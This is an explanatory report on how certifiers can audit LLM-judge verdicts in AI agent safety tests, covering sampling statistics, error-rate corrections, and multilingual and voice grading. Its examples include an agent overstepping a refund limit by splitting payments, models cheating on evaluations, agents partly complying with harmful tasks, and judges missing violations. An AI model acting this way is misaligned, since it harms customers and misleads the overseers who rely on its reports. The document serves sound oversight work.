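A vendor has an obvious reason to ask the certifier to re-grade all 117 of its recorded failures, which takes less than 20 hours. But if the certifier re-grades nothing else, the reported failure rate can fall but can't rise, because the only possible change is from a failure to a pass.

Missed failures are among the 5,718 recorded passes, and they may well outnumber the false alarms. In *UDHRBench*, three of the four language-model judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, with every prompt tested. For one of the three, Fanar, misses outnumbered false alarms by about 14 to one with one prompt and 20 to one with another. Adding examples to the prompt reduced the ratio to about five to one. The fourth judge, ChatGPT, had more false alarms than misses.

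Suppose the certifier draws 300 of the shop's recorded passes at random and finds that the agent behaved acceptably in all of them. This takes 50 hours and puts the share of missed failures below 1%. But 1% of 5,718 is about 57, so the batch could still contain that many missed failures (55 with the small-batch correction). If the 117 recorded failures are all genuine, the true total could be as high as 174, and the failure rate 3.0% instead of 2.0%. To rule out 12 missed failures, about a tenth of the recorded number, the certifier would have to check about 1,260 passes and find no failures, which would take 210 hours.

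The sample is much better at exposing a bad grader. If the grader had missed a failure in one of every 20 passes, as in the earlier example with 286 missed failures, the reviewer would expect to find about 15 missed failures among the 300 sampled passes.

### Correcting the reported rate

When the sample does contain grading errors, the certifier can estimate the failure rate that perfect grading would have found. The standard correction uses the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader records as failures, so a grader with 50% sensitivity misses half of them. Specificity is the share of acceptable responses that the grader records as passes, so a grader with 99% specificity wrongly records one acceptable response in 100 as a failure.

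Recorded failures are a mixture of real failures that the grader caught and false alarms. If θ is the true failure rate:

reported rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms with θ gives:

reported rate = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

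*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula in the same way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for results graded by a language model. They count a correct answer as "positive", so their "sensitivity" measures how well the judge recognises correct answers. A certifier who uses published figures has to check which outcome the author counted as positive, because swapping sensitivity and specificity changes the result.

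For the shop, suppose the grader's sensitivity is 50%. The table shows two values for its specificity that fit the 117 recorded failures.

| Invented batch, sensitivity 50% | Specificity 99.5% | Specificity 98.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded failures | 117 | 117 |
| Real failures among them | 89 | 30 |
| False alarms among them | 28 | 87 |
| Missed failures | 88 | 31 |
| Real failures in total | 177 | 61 |
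| Corrected failure rate | 3.0% | 1.0% |

A difference of one percentage point in specificity triples the corrected rate. The vendor's 2.0% is a third too low at the higher specificity and twice the true figure at the lower one. At a specificity of 98.0%, false alarms alone would account for almost all of the 117, and the corrected rate would be almost zero. Below that specificity, the corrected rate becomes negative, which usually means the specificity was measured on material unlike this batch.

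Specificity matters so much because nearly all of the responses are acceptable. With about 5,700 acceptable responses, a one-point drop in specificity adds about 57 false alarms. A ten-point change in sensitivity has a smaller effect. With specificity at 99.5%, raising sensitivity from 50% to 60% lowers the corrected rate from 3.0% to 2.5%.

### A published error rate with the wrong denominator

Taking the grader's error rates for this formula from a published validation study is risky, because the study may have calculated them with the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a miss rate of 9.6%, but the true figure is about 13%, because the paper divides the misses by all 270 responses. Its "false positive rate" of 3.7% has the same fault, since it is the judge's 10 false alarms divided by all 270 responses. To get the specificity, the certifier has to divide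 the false alarms by the number of acceptable responses and subtract the result from 1.

The paper doesn't give that number, but it reports that 94.4% of the responses the judge flagged were real violations. There were 10 false alarms, so the judge must have caught about 167 to 170 violations. Counting the 26 violations it missed, about 75 responses were acceptable. The false-alarm rate is therefore also about 13%, more than three times the published figure.

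If this judge records failures in 20% of a certifier's tests on a product, the corrected failure rate is 18.8% with the published error rates and 9.5% with the recalculated ones. The mistake happens to make no difference for the paper's own result, a 64.8% attack success rate, which both sets of error rates correct to about 70%.

The paper may also have mislabeled its κ of 0.692. It reports this as the agreement between the two human experts, but the κ between the judge and the human labels would also be 0.692 if there were 193 real violations. A certifier should ask for the four underlying counts (failures caught, failures missed, false alarms and correct passes) so it can calculate every rate itself.

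### When failures are rare

If published error rates are unreliable, the certifier can instead measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity on its own sample. This takes a lot of work for a batch like the shop's. If the true specificity is about 99%, reviewers need to label about 1,500 acceptable responses, which takes 250 hours, to measure it to within half a percentage point either way with 95% confidence. The certifier would then know that the specificity was between 98.5% and 99.5%, the values in the table's two columns, and the corrected rate could still be anywhere from 1% to 3%.

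Sensitivity is hard to measure because a random sample contains so few real failures. If 2% of the agent's responses are real failures, 600 transcripts will include about 12. If the grader catches six of those 12, the estimate of its sensitivity is 50%, give or take 28 points.

The error in the human labels also has to be smaller than the difference the certifier is trying to measure. In one study from the previous section, two people reviewed the same 1,050 exchanges, and the shares they labeled harmful differed by more than five percentage points. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) re-examined 25 apparent false alarms by language-model judges that were checking answers against source documents. None proved to be a false alarm. In 22 cases the judge had found a real error that the reference label didn't cover, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. A certifier who counted all 25 as false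 alarms would underestimate the judges' specificity.

Since the certifier needs people to label a sample anyway, it could simply report the failure rate that those people find and ignore the grader. Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when this is the better choice. If the certifier draws the sample at random, the human-only estimate has a variance of θ(1 − θ) ÷ m, where m is the number of labelled transcripts. For a very large batch, the variance of the corrected rate is about:

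[θ × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − θ) × specificity × (1 − specificity)] ÷ [m × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²]

If the true failure rate is 2% and the automated grader has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99%, the corrected rate has about three times the variance of the human-only estimate, so the certifier would do better to ignore the 5,835 automated verdicts. If the grader's sensitivity were 90%, the corrected rate would have about a quarter less variance than the human-only estimate.

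Lee, Zeng and colleagues also tested seven language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat an estimate from human labels alone, although the strongest judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

Sometimes a certifier only needs to decide whether the failure rate is below a limit, rather than estimate it precisely. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats this decision as a statistical test. The test assumes that the product fails too often, and the certifier approves the product only if the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption. The procedure converts the limit on real failures into a limit on recorded failures, then lowers the second limit to allow for uncertainty about the grader.

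Suppose the shop's certificate allows a failure rate of up to 5%, and the certifier has 300 human labels. Six of these are real failures, of which the grader caught three, and the grader's specificity is about 99%. A true failure rate of 5% would then produce a recorded rate of about 3.5%. The allowance for uncertainty lowers this limit to 1.5%, mostly because the sensitivity estimate rests on only six failures. The agent's recorded rate is 2.0%, which is above the limit, so it fails the test. But a direct test on the 300 human labels would pass it, because six failures are too few for a true rate of 5% to be plausible. With 600 labels in the same proportions, the limit rises to just over 2.0% and the agent barely passes.

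Feng and colleagues ran their simulations with a limit of 25%, far above anything a shop would accept, and they acknowledge that their approximations become less precise for rare failures. They also warn against using the same labels to choose a grader and to measure it. If the certifier tries ten prompts on 300 labelled transcripts and keeps the best one, that prompt's measured accuracy will probably be too high.

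### Combining human and automated verdicts

Prediction-powered inference is a way to use the grader's verdicts without measuring its sensitivity and specificity separately. As *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains, it combines a small labelled sample with automated predictions for a much larger unlabelled one. The version called PPI++, as Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it, amounts to:

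estimate = human failure rate in the sample + λ × (grader's failure rate in the batch − grader's failure rate in the sample)

Suppose reviewers label a random sample of 600 of the shop's transcripts and find 18 failures, or 3.0%. The grader had recorded failures in 15 of the same 600, or 2.5%, compared with 2.0% in the whole batch. Because the sample has a higher rate of recorded failures than the batch, it probably has a higher rate of real failures too. If λ is 1, the estimate is 3.0% + (2.0% − 2.5%), or 2.5%. If λ is 0, the certifier ignores the grader and reports 3.0%. PPI++ sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so λ is close to 0 when the grader is poor.

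This limits the harm a bad grader can do, but a mediocre grader still adds little. For the grader with 50% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the best λ is about 0.5, and the variance falls by at most a quarter. Labelling 600 transcripts then gives about as much precision as labelling 790 without the grader. With λ fixed at 1, as in the original version of the method, there would be no gain. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, tests based on prediction-powered inference usually approved more of the acceptable models than their own test did, especially when the judge was poor.

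The methods also differ in what they assume about the labelled sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that basic prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the share of failures in the labelled set differs from the share in the batch. The sensitivity and specificity formula still works in that case, provided that the grader recognises failures equally well in both sets, and acceptable responses equally well in both sets. A vendor could then measure its grader once and use the result for every product.

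Fiedler tested this shortcut on two models' answers to biology questions, using Mistral Large as the judge. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model, barely better than the 1.00 expected from guessing, and 1.38 for the other. When he applied one set of error rates to both models, the corrected comparison could favour the wrong model with high confidence. In his simulations, a large enough difference between the models made the corrected comparison worse than the uncorrected one.

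A certifier avoids both problems by drawing its own random sample from the vendor's batch, because the sample comes from the same product and has the same mix of responses as the batch. It needs a new sample after the vendor changes the model, even if the grader stays the same.

*ScopeBench* first counts the violations that fixed checks can verify, then adds a language-model judge's estimate for the remaining runs. The judge flags too much, so the paper also gives a corrected rate, but only as a sensitivity analysis beside the verified minimum and the uncorrected estimate. The shop's certifier could follow the same order. A program can add up the refunds in every log with almost no error, which leaves human reviewers more time for harmful advice and other matters of judgement.

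### Looking where graders disagree

If the certifier samples responses at random, reviewers spend most of their time on plain refusals. Real failures are concentrated in the small share of responses on which graders disagree, so the certifier can find far more of them by running a second grader and having reviewers check the disagreements.

In another invented example, a second grader flags 300 of the shop's 5,718 recorded passes. Reviewers read all 300 and find 70 missed failures. They also read 300 random transcripts from the 5,418 that both graders passed, and find none. This is stratified sampling, in which the certifier divides the batch into groups, samples each group at its own rate and applies each result only to the group it came from. The best estimate is 70 missed failures, all among the flagged transcripts.

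Pooling the 600 transcripts would be a serious mistake because it would apply the results to the wrong group. The certifier would calculate a miss rate of 70 ÷ 600, or 11.7%, and conclude that the batch contained 667 missed failures.

With a simple random sample of 600 passes, reviewers would have found only seven or eight of the 70. The stratified sample gives the vendor far more failures to fix and establishes a firm minimum, but it lowers the maximum only slightly. The 300 clean checks in the second group still leave room for about 54 missed failures there, so the total could be as high as 124, compared with about 137 if a simple random sample had turned up eight. Two graders may also miss the same kinds of failure, which can be found only in transcripts that both of them passed. The certifier therefore has to keep sampling those transcripts at random, even when the checks turn up nothing.

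The certifier should also set the sampling rates before the reading starts. If reviewers choose the next transcripts based on what they just found, the ordinary formulas don't apply. Statisticians have extended prediction-powered inference to samples chosen this way, but the calculations are more complicated.

### What factories and financial auditors do

Other industries have used sampling rules for decades. An example in PCAOB's standard uses the clean-sample rule with one item added. An auditor checks 60 items for departures from a company's controls, such as payments without the required approval. The auditor may conclude that the true rate of departures is acceptably unlikely to exceed 5% if the sample contains none, but not if it contains two or more.

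The auditors' 5% is harder to apply here. The PCAOB notes that a payment without a recorded approval may still be proper, so a 5% rate of missing approvals usually means a lower rate of wrong amounts. A missed failure, however, means the agent has already misbehaved. If 5% of the shop's recorded passes were wrong, all 286 of those tests would contain real misbehaviour. The PCAOB also cautions auditors against adopting risk levels from other fields, because an audit combines many related tests and sources of evidence. That difference also gives a certifier with little evidence beyond the test batch a reason not to adopt the auditors' levels.

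The auditors' rules for choosing which items to examine individually and which to sample are more useful. PCAOB tells auditors to examine an item individually if they can't justify any sampling risk for it, for example because an error in that item alone could exceed the tolerable amount. IAASA's standard describes how auditors concentrate on high-value items. Transcripts have no monetary value, but the certifier can group them by how much damage a missed failure would do. It might re-grade every test in which the agent moved money or changed an account, and sample the tests in which the agent only talked.

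In manufacturing, buyers use acceptance sampling to decide whether to accept a batch of goods, called a lot. The best-known standard is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), whose third edition came out in January. ISO says that it suits records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured parts, so it may also suit batches of verdicts, but ISO intends it for a continuing series of lots from one producer with one production process. Much of the buyer's protection comes from switching rules, which tighten the inspection when quality falls and relax it when quality stays high. AIUC-1's quarterly retests may not be such a series, because the vendor may have changed the model, the prompt or the tools between tests, and each change creates a new production process.

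A single test batch is closer to the isolated lots in the second part of the standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020). The buyer names a quality level it wants to reject, and the plan usually keeps the chance of accepting a lot of that quality below 10%. Allowing a 10% chance of accepting a batch with a 5% error rate, rather than a 5% chance, reduces the number of checks required by the clean-sample formula from 59 to 45.

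The analogy with manufacturing holds for re-grading. The verdicts are the lot, a wrong verdict is a defect, and a random sample shows roughly how many defects there are. The analogy fails if the certifier treats the agent's failures as the defects. A factory ships the lot that the inspector sampled, so if 1% of the lot is defective, about 1% of the parts customers receive will be too. But the tester chose the attacks, so the agent's failure rate on them doesn't predict how often real customers will encounter a failure. An agent's failures can also multiply after release, unlike defective parts. A fraudster who discovers that the shop's agent will pay $480 in three instalments can repeat the trick the next day and tell other people how to do it.

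## What changes when tests are long, multilingual or spoken?

The ten minutes allowed for re-grading each of the shop's transcripts are based on a short conversation in a language the reviewer reads. Re-grading takes longer when an agent's transcript runs to hundreds of steps, the customer speaks Telugu, or the test is a phone call. In these cases, the grader can also more easily miss a failure because it never received the evidence.

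### Long tests: the reply, the final state and the steps

Final-state grading checks what the agent left behind after a long test, such as the contents of a database or a folder. Reading the agent's last message is the simplest way to grade, but an agent can break a rule and still end with a polite message. In the coat test, the payment records would show $480 against a limit of $200, whatever the agent told the customer.

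Final-state grading fails when the agent breaks a procedure but still reaches the right result. Suppose the shop's agent must confirm a customer's identity before any refund, and it pays a genuine customer the correct $150 without asking. The reply and the payment records look the same as if it had asked. Skipping the check is still a problem because the next caller may be a thief. Only step-by-step grading, which checks each action against the rules, would reveal it.

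*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) used a simulated refund desk to test whether a model can detect faults from the request and final reply alone. A script handled requests correctly, and a program added one fault to some of the runs, such as a skipped eligibility check or a refund of the wrong amount. This produced 100 correct transcripts and 300 faulty ones, 200 of which had the same final reply as the matching correct run. A mid-sized language model that read only the request and reply flagged between 34% and 76% of those 200, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

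When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 and none of the 100 correct runs. But with this setup it flagged only nine of 50 other transcripts in which the agent's reply contained an invented promise. A tester therefore needs to ask the model about the steps and the reply separately. The runs were only about six steps long, so these results show the effect of what the grader reads, not the effect of length.

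A certifier can test a vendor's grader the same way, by damaging copies of transcripts it knows to be good and running the grader on both versions. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes nine kinds of damage for agent transcripts, including an invented tool call and a wrong value passed to a real tool. The certifier has to compare how often the grader flags each version, because a grader that flags everything would catch all the damaged copies.

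A grader with the whole transcript can still overlook a forbidden action. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 125 rules about forbidden actions for 86 agent tasks, and a program compared these rules with the agents' tool calls and the logs of the services they used. A language-model judge missed 12 (44%) of the 27 violations that the program found. The comparison favours the program, because a violation that no rule described would not count against it. Mohammadi's rule checker caught every fault of four types and none of the other two. One of the types it missed was the invented promise, because none of its rules covered the reply. A judge or a person therefore still has to check what the rules leave out.

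### What happens as transcripts get longer

Reviewers usually need more than ten minutes per agent transcript. In *Counsel* (2026), they took about 20 minutes for a customer-service transcript and 30 for one that involved code. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which examined how AI agents persuade and deceive each other, they took 10 to 40 minutes. If the shop's transcripts took 20 to 30 minutes each, checking 59 in each of the 14 categories would take 275 to 413 hours instead of 138.

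Labelling every step takes far longer. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided 305 desktop-computer tasks into smaller goals and had people record, for each step, which goal the agent was working on and whether it made progress. This took 5 to 20 hours per task. A certifier that only wants a verdict doesn't need this much detail.

How often two reviewers agree depends heavily on the question. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of reviewers marked a list of specific items as passed or failed, and agreed on whether the agent had completed the task in 89% to 99% of long computer-use runs. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, reviewers had to decide whether an agent had used particular kinds of influence on another agent, and agreed on only 68% of answers (κ = 0.27).

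Reviewers also find it hard to agree on where a run went wrong. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps, and 22 graduate students looked for the earliest error that caused each failure. When two students reviewed the same run, they chose the same step 40% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38% of the time. In one run, an agent planning a trip recorded the nightly price of a room as the price for two nights. Later checks corrected a different sum but not this one. The typical run continued for 48 steps after the original error.

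Length is probably part of the reason. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three reviewers agreed almost perfectly on the critical step in customer-service conversations (κ = 0.91) but less well in longer coding runs (κ = 0.67). The second figure overstates agreement because the researchers first removed the 24 of 110 coding runs in which no two reviewers chose the same step.

This disagreement matters less when a certifier is deciding the verdict than when it is looking for other tests with the same fault. But the students in *LongRCA Bench* knew that every run had failed, while a reviewer who re-grades runs recorded as passes doesn't know whether any of them did.

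Language models have the same strengths and weaknesses but cost much less. In *OSWorld-Pro*, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly judged whether the agent had achieved a goal 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a second person. It scored 62 out of 100 on judging whether a goal was possible at all, while the person scored 92. The model's verdicts on all 305 tasks cost about $250, while the human labels took more than 5,000 hours. The best method found the exact faulty step in 30% of 200 sampled runs from *LongRCA Bench* with GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 31.5% with Kimi K3.

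*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how length affects accuracy by asking models to choose the better of two transcripts. Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several models did worse than guessing. No single transcript reached 30,000 tokens, so the longest inputs must have been pairs of unusually long transcripts, and there can't have been many. Grading one transcript at a time is easier than comparing two.

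Another of their findings is more worrying for safety tests. The judges often failed to penalise an agent that behaved well for many turns and then broke a safety rule at the end. The coat test follows this pattern, with several polite refusals before the payments.

Some models become less accurate as transcripts get longer. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven models lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy as transcripts grew from 2 turns to 64, while the other five stayed level or improved. Results on short transcripts did not predict these losses, so a tester has to measure its grader on transcripts as long as the ones in the batch. These can be very long, as in *SearchAuditor* (2026), where failed runs by search agents averaged 65,000 tokens.

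### The same answer in another language

A grader should give the same verdict to an English answer and a faithful translation of it. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested this with five sets of questions and answers with the same content in several languages. The verdicts often changed with the language, especially in languages with little text available for training. Neither larger models nor multilingual training solved the problem. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of this research, puts the average agreement between languages at a κ of about 0.3.

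The judges in that study included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and newer models may be more consistent. Asking the judge in several languages and taking a majority vote is a simple workaround, but it was unreliable in *When Languages Disagree* (2026), where it did substantially worse than a single verdict on two of the test sets. Training the judge to give the same verdict on matching texts worked better and also improved its accuracy. A certifier would have to measure both consistency and accuracy, since a judge can be consistently wrong.

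### The joint exercises by government institutes

Most of that research concerns general questions and answers. The best evidence about safety tests comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This group of government AI bodies from nine countries and the European Union was previously called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first exercise, a 2024 pilot, used Llama 3.1 405B, according to the Korea AI Safety Institute.

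*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which tested chat responses. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which tested agents. In both, people who knew the language graded the same material as the judge models did. The table leaves out the cybersecurity tests, which were a separate part of the work.

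| | Second exercise (February 2025) | Third exercise (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Chat responses on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks | Agents with simulated tools, on fraud and data leaks |
| Languages | English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu |
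| Models under test | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models |
| Tests per language and model | Up to 699 | 156 |
| Judge models | One, unnamed | Two, unnamed |
| Judge and human verdicts differ | 5% or less in four languages, up to 18.9% in the others | 15% to 36% for one judge, 23% to 41% for the other |
| Most disagreement | Japanese, Telugu, Mandarin | Telugu, Hindi, Kiswahili |

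In the second exercise, the most common cause of disagreement was a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. One request was about running a DNA test on a named man's hair. The response mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the sample would need. The human reviewer rejected the response, but the judge accepted it because of the warning.

The ranking of languages is hard to interpret. Japanese had the highest disagreement, at 18.9%, even though it has plenty of training text. Kiswahili was among the four languages at 5% or less, but was then among the worst in the third exercise. Each institute graded its own languages, and most languages had few reviewers and little cross-checking, so part of the difference may come from how strict the reviewers were.

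The judges did worse on agents, though the two exercises used different models and tasks. Some agents started a harmful task and paused to ask a question. Human reviewers failed them for partial compliance, but some judges passed them because the task was unfinished. In one case, a judge wrote that the agent had begun the task but still recorded an "outright refusal". The judges were usually more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin.

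The better judge disagreed with people on 15% of agent tasks even in its best language, so language explains only part of the problem. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part, concludes that judge models can't yet reliably replace people for agent transcripts. The judges were models from mid-2025, and current ones may do better. But for a product like the shop's agent, whose recorded failure rate is 2%, even a 5% disagreement rate would be more than twice the failure rate.

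The Network's later advice for outside evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026), recommends comparing automated grades with human ones on a representative sample, but its scope excludes red-teaming and agent tests.

### Translating before grading

A certifier without a Telugu reader can have the transcripts translated into English and grade the translation. This is cheap and lets the certifier use the grader and reviewers it knows best. The main risk is that the translation is clearer than the original. Vij and colleagues reproduce a Telugu response that switched between two languages and made so little sense that the reviewers could only estimate its meaning. Their English version is an odd but readable biography of a film star, so someone who saw only the English would be grading a better answer than the customer received.

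A literal translation might also make a polite refusal look like an offer to help, which would produce a false alarm. The reviewers noticed that responses in French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi tended to avoid refusing directly.

Some attacks depend on the original wording. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) lists attacks that switch between languages or write words in a different script. A fluent English translation would remove the trick, so the grader could no longer tell what the tester had tried.

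Translation also causes problems earlier, when the tester prepares the tests. In the third exercise, translators sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool. The tool then failed, and a grader might blame the agent. A test can also lose its purpose under different laws. One Cantonese prompt asked for help copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the reviewers applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired.

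To measure how often translation changes the verdict, the certifier can have a fluent reader judge a random sample of the original transcripts and compare those verdicts with the ones based on the English. Under the clean-sample rule, ruling out a 5% error rate takes about ten hours per language, or 138 hours to rule it out in each of the 14 risk categories.

It may be harder to find a reader who knows the language, the safety standard and, for agents, how to read a tool log. Longpre (2025), in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, thinks that even large AI companies probably don't have fluent speakers of every language they serve on their testing teams. Governments also have to share the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), an analysis of the joint exercises, lists Singapore as running the main tests in the second exercise. Kenya supplied the Kiswahili grading and language analysis,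 but there is no record of it running tests itself.

If only one qualified reader is available, the certifier can't measure how closely two readers would agree. It could at least have that reader grade some transcripts twice, a few weeks apart, since reviewers in the second exercise sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

### What a written transcript of a call leaves out

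A transcript doesn't show whether a caller was joking, frightened or sarcastic. It usually lists turns one after another, even if the speakers talked at the same time. It may also contain the wrong words, particularly if the caller has a strong accent or a bad line. Reviewers can skim text, but they have to listen to a call in real time. Hearing 59 twelve-minute calls once takes almost 12 hours, not counting time to replay passages or write down reasons.

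Testers therefore often grade speech as text. *RedVox* (2026), a study of speech model safety in several languages, used GPT-5.5 to grade more than 62,000 results. For spoken requests, GPT-5.5 read a transcript along with the tested model's response. This works if the harm is in the words, as with instructions for a crime, but a grader that reads only a transcript can't tell whether the tested model ignored panic in the speaker's voice.

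Some newer models accept sound directly and can act as audio judges, but they may not use the recording when they judge. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026), researchers gave judges a recording together with a label that was sometimes wrong. The judges rejected wrong labels for the language, which they could recognise from the sound, but often copied wrong labels for the speaker's emotion. If a tester writes "the caller is calm" in the judge's instructions, the judge may just repeat that description. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) raises the concern that tests of what a model can hear reveal little about whether it uses tone of voice when it compares responses.

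*LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested audio models as safety judges of spoken conversations. Audio was most useful when the transcript was unreliable or the harm depended on how someone spoke. Some judges ranked severity better but gave less stable verdicts when they had audio as well as the transcript. Imperfect transcripts affected the judges differently, with the same change of transcript making Gemini a worse judge but improving one of Qwen2.5-Omni's results. A speech recogniser with fewer word errors is therefore not always better for grading, so testers have to check the judge with the recogniser they will use.

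Two benchmarks have designs that a certifier could copy. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), people and models graded spoken conversations from both the audio and transcripts, which shows how much using a transcript changes the result. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, two linguists graded each sample with the same instructions as the judge model. The linguists worked for the company that built the benchmark, so a certifier would want to use its own linguists.

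### Whose mistake was it?

Many voice agents use a speech recogniser to turn the caller's words into text, a language model to decide what to do, and a synthesiser to speak the answer. The tester may use a second recogniser to transcribe the call. A wrong word in the transcript can therefore come from the voice agent or from the tester's recogniser.

| Source of the error | Example from the shop | Did the product fail? | How to find it |
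|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's recogniser | Takes "fifteen" for "fifty", and the agent refunds $50 | Yes | Compare the recording with the agent's log of what it heard |
| Agent's language model | Has the right words but refunds the wrong order | Yes | Compare the agent's log with its tool calls |
| Tester's recogniser | Writes "fifty" in the transcript, although the agent correctly refunded $15 | No | Compare the recording with the transcript |
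| Grader | Has a correct record but applies the wrong limit | Not necessarily | Re-grade the test |

The first error still counts as a failure, even if the vendor argues that its language model acted correctly on the words it received. The certificate covers the whole product, and that argument doesn't help the customer.

A text-only check is least reliable when the tester uses the same speech recogniser as the agent. Both are then likely to wrongly transcribe the amount as "fifty", and the tester's transcript will match the refund. The certifier needs the recording to discover the error, and also needs the agent's own log, the tool calls and the tester's transcript to find out where it started.

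### A 12-minute call in Portuguese

In this invented test, a Brazilian caller wants to exchange a coat that is too small. The shop's agent may not charge a card without the customer's clear consent. The certifier receives the tool log and an English translation of the transcript.

In the fourth minute, the caller gives a house number containing "meia". The word means "half", but Brazilians also use it on the phone for the digit six, short for "half a dozen". The agent correctly enters a 6. The translation has "half", so a reviewer may think the agent made up part of the address and wrongly record a failure.

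In the ninth minute, the agent explains that the larger coat costs $35 more. The caller starts to object while the agent is still talking, and the recogniser drops the half-finished sentence. The agent asks whether to charge the card, the caller laughs and says "pois sim", and the agent charges it. The phrase literally means something close to "well, yes", but Brazilians normally say it sarcastically to mean "yeah, right".

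In the English translation, the caller hears the price, answers "Yes, of course" and pays. The tool log shows the correct amount and a note that the customer agreed, so an automated payment check also finds nothing wrong. A Brazilian reading the original transcript might suspect sarcasm, but only the recording contains the laugh and the interrupted objection. The speech recogniser transcribed the important words correctly, but the agent took them as agreement. The grader then applied the right rule to a misleading translation and missed the failure.

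The quickest reliable check is to listen to the half-minute before each charge. The tool log gives the time of each payment, so a program can cut out the clips and a Brazilian Portuguese speaker can judge whether the customer agreed. If a batch has 300 such calls and the agent charged a card in 40 of them, the listener needs about 80 minutes at two minutes per clip. Hearing all 300 calls would take 60 hours. The listener should also hear some complete calls chosen at random, because the clips won't reveal failures that leave no entry in the log, such as reading another customer's address aloud.

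## Can AI models do the re-checking?

An AI model can read every transcript in a batch, which few certifiers could afford to have people do. In the test of desktop-computer tasks described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts cost about 80 cents per task. At that price, one pass over the online shop's 5,835 transcripts would cost less than $5,000, while people would need 970 hours to read them. But the reviewer is the same kind of system as the automated grader it is checking, so it may miss the same failures.

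### How an AI-assisted review works

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, uses AI reviewers to look for cheating, which means getting credit for a task without solving it as intended. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the system. It sends each reviewer model a prompt with three parts:

- a list of the known kinds of cheating for that set of tests, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore, and an "other" category
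- the transcript, including tool calls and their results
- facts about the test, such as the original grader's score and the intended solution

For each kind of cheating it finds, the reviewer model returns a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. Three different models review each transcript, and the system combines their scores. CAISI reports the cases with an average confidence of 5 or more.

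The message numbers save a lot of time. In the coat test, a reviewer model could point to the three $160 payments, and a person could confirm the failure in a minute or two.

A reviewer model's accuracy also depends on the background facts it is given. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that reviewer models had trouble working out from the transcript alone whether the tested model had solved the task, and that they raised false alarms about legitimate solutions. They became much more reliable once they were given the intended solutions. For the shop, the equivalent is a pass condition stating that the $200 limit applies to the customer's total, with a split refund as an example of a failure.

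However, a certifier should leave the original verdict out of the reviewer model's prompt. CAISI includes the verdict because it is looking for successes that the model didn't earn. A certifier's re-grading has to be independent of the first verdict, and a reviewer model given "pass" in its prompt may simply repeat it. The certifier can compare the two verdicts afterwards.

CAISI recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewer models, for example by asking them to flag every internet search, because people can discard false alarms but never see the cases that the models fail to flag. CAISI's staff read the flagged cases, refined the rules and stored their own labels to test later versions. When the models disagreed, the staff checked whether a rule was unclear.

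The averaging step needs more caution because it can hide a failure that only one reviewer model flags. Suppose one model flags the split refund and scores it 10, while the other two flag nothing. If no flag counts as zero, the average is 3.3 and nobody looks at the transcript. A certifier looking for missed failures should send any confident flag to a person instead of relying on the average.

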